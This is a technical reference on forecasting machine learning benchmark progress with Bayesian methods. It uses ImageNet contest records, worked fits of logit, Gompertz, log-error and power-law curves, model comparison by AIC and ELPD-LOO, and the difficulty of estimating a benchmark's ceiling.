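# Bayesian extrapolation of machine learning benchmark trends

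## Benchmark records, saturation and the basics of Bayesian forecasting

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers and a rule for scoring a system's answers. Because every system takes the same test, results from different groups and years are comparable, and the best score achieved up to each date forms a record series, or frontier. Forecasters extend this series to predict how good systems will be at a given date, or where progress on the test will stop. They usually choose a functional form (a family of curves, such as straight lines, exponentials or S-shaped logistic curves), fit it to the past records and extend the fitted curve into the future.

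Bayesian extrapolation assigns a probability to every curve in a family instead of choosing a single best one. It then updates those probabilities with the data and forecasts a range of possible scores with their probabilities. Few published studies do this in full for the history of a benchmark. Many of the well-known extrapolations are ordinary least-squares fits, whose error bars mean something different from the spread of a Bayesian forecast.

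### ImageNet and its records

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by the noun that describes them. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that it contains 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. "ImageNet accuracy" nearly always refers to accuracy on a smaller test with 1,000 categories, which was used in an annual contest that began in 2010. Contestants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled images, ran them on test images whose labels the organisers withheld, and submitted the predictions to a server for scoring.

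Each photograph carries one label, even when it shows several things. Nothing in a picture of a strawberry beside an apple reveals which of the two the annotator named. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image and counted the image as correct if any guess matched. Top-5 error is the share of images on which all five miss:

top-5 error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here N is the number of images, and dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for image i matches the label and 1 otherwise. Top-1 error counts only the program's most confident guess. Accuracy is 100% minus error. In the early contests, the entries ranked in the same order by top-1 error, top-5 error and a third measure that penalised gross confusions more than near misses. From 2012 the organisers used top-5 alone.

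| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (the network later known as AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% |
| 2017 | WMW (SENet) | 2.25% |

The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the 2015 figure comes from the winners' slides, *Deep Residual Learning* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). The 2016 and 2017 figures come from the organisers' results pages (ImageNet 2016, ImageNet 2017). All eight winning entries used only the images the contest supplied. SuperVision also submitted an entry trained on additional ImageNet images, which had an error of 15.3%. By 2017 the organisers ran separate tracks for "provided" and "external" data. Outside images brought no advantage that year, when the best external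 entry had an error of 2.71%.

Two features of this series matter for extrapolation. First, the test changed in the early years. The organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, and only 639 appear in every contest from 2010 to 2014. Second, the error dropped sharply in 2012, when SuperVision replaced hand-designed image features with a deep neural network of 60 million parameters. The error fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011 and by 9.4 points the following year. Nobody could have expected the larger drop from a curve drawn through the first two points.

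After 2017, new records appeared in papers and on public leaderboards. The next table lists every result since June 2019 that set a record in OpenCodePapers' *Image classification on ImageNet* or, for top-5, in Papers With Code 2's *Image Classification on ImageNet*. A dash means the model set no record on that measure or the lists give no figure.

| Date of paper | Model | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Extra training data |
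|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | FixResNeXt-101 | 86.4% | 98.0% | yes |
| November 2019 | Noisy Student | 88.4% | – | yes |
| December 2019 | BiT-L | – | 98.46% | yes |
| March 2020 | FixEfficientNet-L2 | 88.5% | – | yes |
| March 2020 | Meta Pseudo Labels | 90.2% | 98.8% | yes |
| November 2021 | Florence | – | 99.02% | yes |
| March 2022 | Model soups | 90.98% | – | yes |
| May 2022 | CoCa | 91.0% | – | yes |

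Leaderboards do not reliably show whether a model used extra training data. Papers With Code 2 lists Florence and BiT-L as "No", although both were pretrained on far larger image collections. The current top-1 record holder clearly used extra data, since Google's summary of *CoCa* describes pretraining on web-scale image-caption pairs as well as annotated images. Models trained only on the benchmark's images score several points lower. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% as an improvement on earlier designs of its kind. A rise in the overall record therefore reflects both better methods and more data, and a curve fitted to it extrapolates both together.

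Two papers report ImageNet top-1 accuracy above CoCa's 91.0%. *OmniVec* (2023) reports 92.4% and its successor *OmniVec2* (2025) reports 93.6%, but *OmniVec2* also contains a figure of 89.3% for ImageNet, which is the one OpenCodePapers lists. CodeSOTA's tracker *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), updated in May 2026, still ranks CoCa first. CoCa's 91.0% looks like the safer record to use. Using it means that the record did not change in the four years after May 2022, whereas accepting the OmniVec results means that it kept rising, so the choice determines a good part of the forecast.

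The two tables also cannot be joined into one series, because the contest used hidden test images, whereas later papers report scores on 50,000 validation images with public labels. The dates are approximate, because a score added in a later version of a paper can carry the paper's original date. The forecasting site Metaculus asked users to predict the best top-1 accuracy as of 14 January 2022 in *What will the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet be*. It resolved the question at 88.3%, although OpenCodePapers dates a 90.2% result to March 2020. Evidently the two sites were not counting the same results, so a forecast of 90% would have been nearly right by OpenCodePapers' figures but too high by Metaculus's.

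### Who still uses the test

Groups that build vision models still report ImageNet results. *ViT-5* calls ImageNet the most widely used benchmark for vision backbones, the general-purpose networks on which other vision systems are built. *LiAuto-MindViT* (September 2026) uses it to compare a new backbone with its rivals. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), which describes a large industrial system, claims a record 89.3% for linear probing, a stricter setting in which the trained network stays frozen and only a simple classifier on top of it learns the 1,000 categories.

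Developers of general-purpose language models now compete mainly on reasoning, coding and mathematics, which photograph-labelling tests such as ImageNet don't measure. Forecasters' attention has shifted too. Metaculus drew 48 forecasters to its ImageNet question and lists 739 for its question on the top 2026 score in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles.

ImageNet was also no longer useful for its original purpose. A trained human makes about 5% top-5 errors, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and ResNet went below that in 2015. The organisers retired the classification contest two years later, and the textbook describes the benchmark's job as "essentially done". Some of the remaining errors are mistakes in the labels.

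### Three meanings of saturation

People describe all this by saying that ImageNet is saturated. "Saturated" can mean three different things, and arguments about benchmark forecasts often go wrong because people use different meanings.

A curve's ceiling is the best score it can ever reach. For error rates, the equivalent is the floor, or irreducible error. The ceiling may be 100% accuracy, or lower if some questions are ambiguous or wrongly marked. Forecasters do not observe the ceiling, so they assume or estimate it.

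A saturation date is the date at which a fitted trend comes within a stated distance of its ceiling. The definition needs a distance because most curves with a ceiling approach it without ever reaching it. For example, if the gap to the ceiling is 20 points today and halves every year, the trend comes within d points after log₂(20/d) years, which is 4.3 years for one point and 7.6 years for a tenth of a point.

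A benchmark loses discrimination when its scores no longer distinguish strong systems. CoCa's score of 91.0% exceeds the 90.98% of Model soups by about ten of the 50,000 test images. If those images are treated as a random sample of possible test images, the number classified correctly has a standard deviation of about 64 (√(50,000 × 0.91 × 0.09)), so the lead gives almost no information about which system is better.

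A benchmark can stop distinguishing between models long before any trend curve nears its ceiling. The organisers of the ImageNet contest closed it when top-5 error stood at 2.25%, and Florence later cut that error to 0.98%, less than half. A benchmark can also remain useful to some users after others have stopped needing it. The best model in *ViT-5* leads the previous best convolutional network by half a point, roughly three times the chance error, so the test still has some use for ranking backbones of similar size. A forecast that the record will level off at 92% in 2030 therefore does not predict when people will stop caring about the record.

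### What goes on the horizontal axis

Most forecasts put calendar time on the horizontal axis, and this section mainly does the same because the aim is to predict how good systems will be in a given year. But progress comes from researchers, whose numbers change. Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, counted 35 entries to the contest in 2010, 15 in 2011, 172 in 2016 and 115 in 2017. Extrapolating a trend in calendar time assumes that the effort behind it will continue in its old pattern.

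Some models use a record's position in the sequence of records, instead of its date, as the time axis. They describe how much each record improves on the last and ignore the time between them. CoCa's record came two months after that of Model soups, which came two years after that of Meta Pseudo Labels, but the three are evenly spaced on this axis. Such a model can estimate how much room for improvement remains without any assumption about pace, but predicting dates requires an additional model of how often records are set.

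The remaining choice for the horizontal axis is computing power. A curve of score against training computation shows how much the score would rise with ten times more computation, but turning that into a date also requires a forecast of how fast computation will grow. While computation grows steadily, plotting scores against time or computation gives similar curves. The blogger srconstantin made this point about image recognition, arguing that steady progress over time implies roughly constant returns to computing power if Moore's law continues.

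That post also corrects its author's earlier claim that image recognition was slowing down, which was based on smaller gains in accuracy each year. Accuracy has to flatten as it approaches 100%, whatever the pace of research. The logarithm of the error rate does not have to flatten, and it falls in a straight line if the error shrinks by the same proportion each year. The yearly improvement in the contest results dropped from 5.0 percentage points in 2014 to 0.6 in 2016 and 0.7 in 2017, which looks like a halt. The error rate shrank by 43%, 16% and 25% in those years, which looks like a slowdown at most.

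### Bayes' rule on a 100-question test

The machinery of Bayesian forecasting is easiest to see with one unknown number. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the questions are a random draw from a very large pool. Let p be the share of the whole pool that it would get right. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each value of p in the light of the data:

P(p | data) = P(data | p) × P(p) / P(data)

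P(p) is the prior, the probability of a value of p before the test. P(data | p) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this result if that value were true. P(p | data) is the posterior, the probability of the value after the test. The denominator is the same for all values of p and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

The calculation can be done by hand if p can only be 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, each with a prior probability of one third. The likelihood of 80 correct answers out of 100 is C(100, 80) × p⁸⁰ × (1−p)²⁰, where C(100, 80) is the number of ways to choose which 80 are right.

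| Value of p | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1/3 | 0.0076 | 0.0025 | 7.0% |
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.0993 | 0.0331 | 91.9% |
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.0004 | 1.1% |

The products sum to 0.0360, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. In reality p can take any value between 0 and 1. With a flat prior over that range, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 81 (correct answers plus one) and 21 (wrong answers plus one). Its mean is 81/102, or 79.4%, and 95% of its probability lies between about 71% and 87%. That range is a 95% credible interval, meaning that p lies inside it with 95% probability, given the model and the prior. If the questions were unusually easy, or had leaked into the training data, the interval would be wrong, and its width would not reveal the problem.

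The prior can shift the estimate. If earlier evidence, equivalent to about 45 right answers out of 50, had suggested a stronger system, the same 80 out of 100 would give a mean of 83% and an interval of 77% to 89%. A hundred answers largely outweigh a mild prior. Eight annual records constrain a curve with three or four unknown parameters much less, so priors matter far more in benchmark extrapolation than in this example.

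A forecaster mostly wants to predict the next score rather than estimate p. The posterior predictive distribution gives the probability of each future result, averaged over all values of p in proportion to their posterior probability. For a fresh draw of 100 questions, under the flat prior, it has a mean of 79.4 correct answers and a 95% range of about 67 to 90. This range is wider than the credible interval for p because it includes random variation in the new draw as well as uncertainty about the system. Each has a standard deviation of about four questions, and their combined standard deviation is 5.7. If a forecaster reports only the uncertainty about p, new scores will fall outside the interval more often than its stated percentage implies.

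With several unknowns (a ceiling, a speed, a midpoint, the size of the scatter) there is usually no formula for the posterior, because the denominator P(data) is a sum over all combinations of their values. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids computing this sum. In the simplest version, the computer starts at some combination, proposes a small random step, and compares prior × likelihood at the old and new combinations. It always accepts a step to a more probable combination. It accepts a step to a less probable one with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old, and otherwise stays put. P(data) cancels in this ratio. In the example above, a proposed step from 0.8 to 0.7 has a ratio of 0.0076/0.0993, so the computer accepts it about once in 13 tries. After enough steps, the chain has visited each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the visited combinations serve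 as a sample from the posterior.

For a benchmark, each posterior sample is a complete curve. Extending all the curves to a future date and adding the scatter gives the posterior predictive distribution for the score on that date. Downey and Slavitt, in *How Classifiable Is It? (Part 2)*, did this for record scores in data-science competitions, using the sampling library PyMC. Their model includes a parameter called the limit, which is a floor on the error. Using the first 28 days of one competition, they got a posterior for the limit that left modest room for improvement, and a predictive distribution in which competitors would use only part of that room before the end. The actual scores were close to that prediction. They use ImageNet only as an illustration. An observer in 2017, when top-1 accuracy was near 80%, might have guessed from the trend that there was room left, and models have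 since passed 90%. They say it is "not obvious" whether there is room left now, and they did not run the calculation.

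## How the choice of curve decides the forecast

At the end of 2017, a forecaster had eight ImageNet contest results to extend, with top-5 error falling from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017. A straight line fitted to the error rates reaches zero in the middle of 2016, before the last contest. A straight line fitted to their logarithms never reaches zero and gives 0.62% for 2020. A power law fitted to the same results gives 2.0% for 2020, when the actual record was 1.2%.

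These three curves have the same number of adjustable parameters and are fitted to the same data, but they differ in what they imply about diminishing returns. With a series this short, the forecaster mostly has to choose that assumption rather than infer it from the data.

### The common curves

In the formulas below, A is accuracy as a fraction between 0 and 1, E = 1 − A is the error rate, t is time and log is the natural logarithm. In the power law, n is either time since a chosen start or an amount of computing power. The other letters are parameters to estimate.

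| Functional form | Formula | Ceiling | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in accuracy | A = a + bt | none | passes 100% on a definite date |
| Straight line in log error | E = E₀ × e^(−kt) | 100% | error shrinks by the same proportion every year |
| Straight line in logit | log(A/(1−A)) = a + bt | 100% | fastest at 50%, then close to the log-error line |
| Logistic with free ceiling | A = L / (1 + e^(−r(t−m))) | L | fastest at half of L, then levels off at L |
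| Gompertz | A = L × exp(−b × e^(−ct)) | L | fastest at 37% of L, then levels off at L |
| Power law | E = c × n^(−β) | 100% | error keeps falling, but by a smaller proportion for each extra unit of n |

A straight line fitted to accuracy has no diminishing returns. If scores rose four points last year, the forecast is four more next year, even if only two are left to gain. Some charts fit an exponential curve to accuracy instead, so the forecast gains grow each year and the curve passes 100% sooner. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises four such charts by the management professor Ethan Mollick. One of them shows scores on GDPval, a test in which experts compare AI systems' work with that of professionals. Its exponential curve is fitted to five scores and doubles every 237 days. The curve stood at 87% on 5 March 2026, so it was due to pass 100%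 around 21 April.

One way to keep a straight line from forecasting impossible scores is to clip it at 0% and 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a clipped line as an alternative to its S-shaped curve, but uses a model's estimated capability in place of time. Fitting a clipped line over time assumes that scores rise at a constant rate until they reach 100% and then stop.

A straight line in log error assumes that error falls by the same proportion in each equal period, so going from 20% error to 10% takes as long as going from 2% to 1%. This is a strong assumption when few errors remain, because those errors tend to include ambiguous questions and wrong labels, which better methods cannot fix.

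Progress on the logit line is slow when a system solves almost nothing and again when little remains, because the yearly gain is proportional to A × (1 − A). Accuracy grows almost exponentially while it is low. Above about 90%, the curve behaves nearly like the log-error line, because the logit equals log A minus log E and log A is close to zero.

The logistic and Gompertz curves both allow a ceiling below 100%. The difference between them is clearest in their growth equations, which *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), a paper on robot adoption, sets side by side:

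logistic: dA/dt = r × A × (1 − A/L)

Gompertz: dA/dt = r × A × log(L/A)

The proportional growth rate of a logistic barely changes at first, falling from 0.99r at 1% of the ceiling L to 0.90r at 10%. A Gompertz curve's rate halves over the same range, from 4.6r to 2.3r. Its absolute growth also peaks earlier, at L/e, with 63% of the rise still to come, against 50% for the logistic. If the yearly gains on a test begin to shrink when the score is 40%, a logistic therefore puts the ceiling at 80% and a Gompertz curve puts it at 109%. The scores provide little information about L until they have clearly begun to flatten.

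With a power law, each doubling of n multiplies the error by 2^(−β), so each halving of the error needs a larger increase in n than the last. If n is years since a chosen start, the error falls by a fraction of about β/n a year, which for β = 1.3 is 16% in year 8 and 8% in year 16. If n is computing power and grows by a constant factor every year, the log of the error falls in a straight line over time. Calling a trend a power law therefore means little without saying what n measures.

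The choice of vertical scale involves a similar assumption. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* takes the logarithm of one measure, the length of task that a system can complete, to make progress approximately linear. This is sensible for fitting, but other scales would rank the models identically, and a trend that is straight on one scale can curve on another. A straight line on a log scale therefore does not show that the underlying ability grows at a steady rate.

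### A log-error line through the ImageNet contests

The case for log error on ImageNet started with graphs. In 2017 the blogger who had withdrawn an earlier claim that image recognition was slowing down plotted negative log error against time for six image benchmarks. All the plots rose, except possibly the one for MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), and some were clearly linear. The ImageNet series also looked linear. The blogger judged this by eye, without fitting a slope or giving an interval.

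The following fit is this reference's own calculation, and it uses the eight contest winners' errors from the previous section. The model is

log Eₜ = α + β × (t − 2013.5) + scatter

with normally distributed scatter of standard deviation σ, independent from year to year. Subtracting 2013.5, the middle of the period, makes α the average level. The priors are flat for α, β and log σ. Under these priors the posterior has an exact formula, so there is no need for Markov chain Monte Carlo.

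The posterior for the slope β is a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution because σ is estimated from the same eight points. It has six degrees of freedom (eight points minus two line parameters), a centre of −0.400 and a scale of 0.024. The 95% credible interval runs from −0.459 to −0.341. This means the error fell by about 33% a year, with an interval of 29% to 37%, and halved roughly every 1.7 years. The estimated scatter is s = 0.156, so a typical result lies about 16% from the line.

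For a future year the posterior predictive distribution of log E is also a Student-t with six degrees of freedom. Its centre is the extended line and its scale is

s × √(1 + 1/8 + (t − 2013.5)²/42)

The 1 under the root is the scatter of the new result, the 1/8 is the uncertainty about the line's level, and the last term is the uncertainty about its slope. (The 42 is the sum of the squared distances of the eight years from 2013.5.) The slope term grows with distance, from 1.01 in 2020 to 1.72 in 2022. Converting back from logarithms gives these forecasts:

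| Year | Median forecast of top-5 error | 95% predictive interval | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.62% | 0.35% to 1.07% | 1.2% |
| 2022 | 0.28% | 0.15% to 0.53% | 0.98% |

Both records fall above the intervals. The model assigned a probability of 1.3% to an error of 1.2% or more in 2020, and about 0.15% to an error of 0.98% or more in 2022. Progress slowed to well below the fitted rate.

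The comparison is not quite fair, because the later records were set with extra training data and when the test labels were public. Both should have helped the later systems, so a like-for-like comparison would probably make the forecast's miss larger.

A forecaster in 2017 could have seen that the results for 2011, 2012 and 2013 all lie above the line and those for 2014, 2015 and 2016 all lie below it. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* treats such runs as a sign of poor fit, because points should scatter randomly around a curve that fits well. The runs also count against the assumption of independent scatter, which the formula for the interval relies on. With only eight points, two runs of three are weak evidence, but the forecaster could reasonably have widened the interval.

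With flat priors, the Bayesian version gives exactly the same line and interval limits as ordinary least squares. Only the interpretation differs. If the model is right, the Bayesian interval contains the next result with the stated probability. The forecast missed because the model was wrong.

### Computing power on the horizontal axis

Around 2020 the same question about functional form arose with computing power in place of time. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, collected over a thousand papers and found 51 ImageNet models whose computation they could work out or estimate. They fitted two forms by least squares, with C for the computation of one pass through the network:

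power law ("polynomial"): log₁₀ E = −0.51 − 0.11 × log₁₀ C

exponential: E = 0.31 − 0.06 × log₁₀ C

The power law explained 43% of the variance and the exponential form 36%. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the first refers to the logarithm of the error and the second to the error itself. Under the power law, computation grows with about the ninth power of performance, defined as the inverse of the error, so halving the error takes roughly 500 times as much computation. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent is 7 to 13.9. Under the exponential form, each tenfold increase in computation removes six percentage points of error, so the error reaches zero at a finite amount of computation.

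They then added the year as a second explanatory variable in the power law. R² rose to 0.55 and the coefficient on computation stayed at −0.11. The coefficient on the year was −0.04, so at a fixed amount of computation the error fell by about 9% a year, and three years of better methods reduced the error about as much as a tenfold increase in computing power. This regression separates the effects of computation and better methods, which a curve over calendar time combines. A power law in computation can also look like a straight line when log error is plotted against time. If computation grew tenfold every year, the −0.11 alone would lower the error by 22% a year.

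For their projections Thompson and colleagues used a smaller set of 13 ImageNet models whose papers reported the hardware and running time. The fits were again close, with an R² of 0.45 for the power law and 0.48 for the exponential form. The projections were not close at all:

| Top-1 error | Computation needed, power law | Computation needed, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (the record then) | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
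| 5% | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| 1% | 10²⁸ | 10¹²⁰ |

Computation here is in billions of operations. The figure of 10¹²⁰ comes from the exponential form, which for these models gives 1/E = −4.15 + 0.87 × log₁₀ C. An error of 1% means 1/E = 100, so log₁₀ C = 104.15/0.87, or about 120. The 13 data points could not settle the choice between 10²⁸ and 10¹²⁰, since the R² values of the two fits differed by only 0.03, and Thompson and colleagues reported both. They did not expect anyone to use that much computation, and presented the figures as a measure of how much more efficient the methods would have to become.

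### Scoring curves with AIC and ELPD-LOO

Adding parameters to a curve never lowers its R², so a forecaster who picks the curve with the highest R² will tend to pick the most flexible one. Two scores are meant to correct for this.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is

AIC = 2k − 2 log L̂

where k is the number of estimated parameters, including the scatter, and L̂ is the highest likelihood that the curve can give the data. Lower is better. With normal scatter, AIC equals n × log(SSR/n) + 2k plus a constant, where n is the number of points and SSR is the sum of squared residuals. The 2k term is an estimate of how much a fitted curve flatters itself on the data it has already seen. Only differences in AIC matter. A curve that is Δ points worse has a relative support of e^(−Δ/2), which is 0.37 for a difference of two points and less than 0.01 for a difference of ten.

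ELPD-LOO, the expected log predictive density under leave-one-out cross-validation, measures prediction directly:

ELPD-LOO = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | all data except yᵢ)

To compute ELPD-LOO, the forecaster removes one point, finds the posterior from the rest, and records the logarithm of the probability density that the posterior predictive distribution gives to the missing point. The score is the sum of these logarithms over all points, and higher is better. ELPD-LOO uses the whole posterior, while AIC uses only the best-fitting parameter values. With a lot of data and simple models, the two usually agree, and AIC is close to −2 times ELPD-LOO.

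The next table, also calculated for this reference, gives both scores for five curves fitted to the eight ImageNet results. Each curve has two parameters plus the scatter, with flat priors as before. The Gompertz ceiling is fixed at 100%, and the power law counts the 2010 contest as n = 1. Because the curves use different scales, each is converted into a probability density for the error itself before scoring. AIC and ELPD-LOO are shown as differences from the best curve.

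| Curve | AIC difference | ELPD-LOO difference | Forecast for 2020 (95% interval) | Forecast for 2022 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit line | 0 | 0 | 0.52% (0.29–0.93) | 0.21% (0.11–0.42) |
| Gompertz | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.57% (0.32–1.00) | 0.24% (0.13–0.47) |
| Log-error line | 1.1 | −0.5 | 0.62% (0.35–1.07) | 0.28% (0.15–0.53) |
| Straight line in accuracy | 15.7 | −7.8 | −14% | −22% |
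| Power law | 15.7 | −10.0 | 2.0% (0.64–6.4) | 1.6% (0.50–5.4) |
| Actual record | | | 1.2% | 0.98% |

The scores rule out only the straight line in accuracy, whose forecasts are impossible anyway. They cannot distinguish between the logit, Gompertz and log-error curves, which give similar forecasts, and all of these are too optimistic.

The power law has the worst ELPD-LOO of the five curves, yet its forecasts came closest, and its intervals contain both records. This is not a reason to prefer power laws, because the forecasts have other problems. The 2018 forecast is 2.6%, worse than the 2.25% already achieved in 2017, and a record cannot get worse. The 2020 interval is so wide that it would have contained almost any outcome, and the forecasts depend on the arbitrary decision to start counting in 2010. The power law did better because it assumes that progress slows down, as it did. That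 slowdown had not happened yet, so it did not improve the curve's ELPD-LOO.

Leave-one-out prediction also differs from forecasting because it can use results from later years. To predict the 2014 result, the procedure may use those from 2013 and 2015. Six of the eight predictions are for years between known points, one goes back to 2010, and one goes forward one year. The forecasts for 2020 and 2022 go forward three and five years.

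Independence is another difficulty. Cross-validation needs data that divide into separate pieces, ideally independent given the model, according to *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013). Records don't fit this description well, since each can only equal or beat the one before and usually builds on it. The paper on robot adoption is an extreme case. It compares growth curves on twelve data points using AICc, a version of AIC for small samples, and puts the Gompertz curve 37 AICc units and the logistic 58 units behind the best curve. The intermediate data points follow a single Morgan Stanley scenario and are not independent observations, so these margins, which would normally be decisive, show only which formula most resembles the scenario.

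### Curves fitted to language-model benchmarks

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared functional forms on five language-model benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science). For each benchmark, he took the highest score up to each date among 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. He fitted a four-parameter logistic, a four-parameter Gompertz curve and a straight line to each series and chose the form with the lowest AIC. These fits are not Bayesian. The table shows how far each form's AIC is above the lowest on that benchmark, so the chosen form has a value of 0.

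| Benchmark | Points | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line | Ceiling of the chosen form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 94% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 | none |
| MATH | 9 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 0 | none |
| HumanEval | 10 | 1.1 | 0 | 2.3 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 0 | 0.1 | 12.9 | 92% |

The logistic and the straight line each won twice and the Gompertz curve won once, but most of the margins are small. The logistic and the Gompertz curve are never more than 1.3 points apart. On MMLU the straight line is 1.1 points behind the logistic, so it has more than half as much support. The only large gaps are on MATH, where the straight line wins by 7.5 points, and on GPQA Diamond, where it loses by 12.9.

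Even these are doubtful with so few points. AIC's penalty of 2k is accurate for large samples and too lenient for small ones, and AICc adds a further 2k(k+1)/(n−k−1). The curves with four parameters have k = 5 once the scatter counts, and the straight line has k = 3. For the seven points of MMLU, the extra penalty is 60 for the logistic and 8 for the line. When this reference applies the correction to Krakauer's figures, the straight line wins on all five benchmarks. (If k leaves out the scatter, the logistic keeps GPQA Diamond by about two points.)

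This result is awkward because a straight line is the only candidate that must eventually fail. Across all the models in Krakauer's data, MATH scores rose by about 34 points a year, enough to cover the entire scale in three years. The correction shows that seven to ten records cannot support a four-parameter curve, not that scores will keep rising in a line. Krakauer warns that the small sample makes rigorous conclusions provisional.

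The fitted ceilings deserve the same caution. A ceiling of 104% on a test that stops at 100% only means that scores had not yet levelled off enough to locate one. For GPQA Diamond, the fitted ceiling was 92%, but Mollick's chart of the same test already included scores of about 94% in March 2026. The two collections may count scores differently, but if they don't, the ceiling was too low within a few months.

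### Why curves that agree on the past can part later

If an exponential and a logistic have the same early growth, the exponential is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − A/L), where A/L is the share of its ceiling that the logistic has reached. At 1% of the ceiling the gap is 1%. At 10% it is 11%, which is less than the typical scatter of 16% around the ImageNet line. At half the ceiling the exponential is twice as high. The two curves therefore fit the early part of the series equally well, and AIC, ELPD-LOO and R² do not favor either one.

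The organisation METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that they complete in half of their attempts. METR fitted an exponential to horizons that had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve with a free ceiling to the horizons of 15 of the same AI systems. The curve's midpoint, where growth is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025, which had already passed. The paper also fitted a model that multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for basic ability and one for reasoning. Its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then level off while the exponential keeps climbing.

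Ge and colleagues' logistic had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted it by minimising errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm. A few recent models with long horizons dominate the total error on the unlogged scale, so a curve fitted on that scale has a large advantage. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curves only on data used to fit them. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a forecast.

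*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian analysis, found a similar tie among four shapes for the growth of ability. Their ELPD-LOO scores differ by at most about six points, and they give similar estimates for the past but very different forecasts.

Forecasters sometimes break such ties on practical grounds. In *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models answering without written-out reasoning, the exponential had an R² of 0.87, a hyperbolic curve (one that reaches infinity on a finite date) had 0.82, and a straight line had 0.46. The gap between the first two is small, but two other considerations favoured the exponential. The hyperbola's explosion date varied widely when the fit was repeated on resampled data, and an exponential gives a convenient doubling time. That instability is a good reason to distrust a fitted explosion date, but neither it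 nor convenience is evidence that the exponential will continue.

The ImageNet series also shows how the choice between curves that fit about equally well can decide the forecast. Suppose that 0.8 points of the top-5 error can never go away, for instance because of bad labels, and that only the rest shrinks by a constant proportion each year. Fitted to the same eight contest results, this curve scores 0.3 points better than the plain log-error line on AIC, if the floor does not count as an estimated parameter, and the two are equal on ELPD-LOO to within 0.01. Its forecasts of 1.16% for 2020 and 0.94% for 2022 are within 0.04 points of the actual records, 1.2% and 0.98%. This is not a success for the method, because the 0.8 was chosen in hindsight. A forecaster in 2017 could have found a reason to prefer a floor of 0.8% to a floor of zero only outside the series, for example by checking how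 many of ImageNet's labels were wrong.

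## Estimating the ceiling of a benchmark

Scores far below a benchmark's ceiling barely depend on where the ceiling lies, which is why forecasters have to look for it outside the series. The logistic curve makes this easy to see. With K for the ceiling, r for the speed and t₀ for the midpoint, the formula from the previous section becomes

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Long before the midpoint the exponential term is much larger than 1, so leaving out the 1 changes little:

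A(t) ≈ K × e^(r(t − t₀)) = (K × e^(−r × t₀)) × e^(rt)

Early in the curve, the ceiling K and the midpoint t₀ affect scores almost only through the product K × e^(−r × t₀). Early scores determine this product and the growth rate r, but they fit any ceiling about equally well if the midpoint moves to match. If r is 0.5 a year, doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint 1.4 years later (log(2)/r) leaves the early curve almost unchanged.

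### Why the posterior follows the prior

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if unlimited data would reveal its value. The ceiling of an exact logistic curve is identifiable because three noise-free scores would be enough to calculate it (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, *Sigmoids behaving badly*, 2021). Real scores are noisy, so the ceiling is only weakly identified. The blog post *How to think about "identifiability" in Bayesian inference?* (2014) describes such a parameter as one identified from the prior but not the likelihood.

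A logistic curve with growth rate r, midpoint t₀ and ceiling K can also be described by r, K and the product Ke^(−rt₀). The likelihood of the early scores depends on r and the product but hardly at all on K, so Bayes' rule barely updates K. A forecaster who starts by thinking that every ceiling between 50% and 100% is equally likely will still think so after ten early scores. The posterior interval for the ceiling therefore reflects the forecaster's own assumption, not the scores. A prior on the midpoint can also restrict the ceiling by accident, because a higher ceiling implies a later midpoint when r and the product are fixed. A prior that rules out midpoints after 2030, for example, also rules out the highest ceilings.

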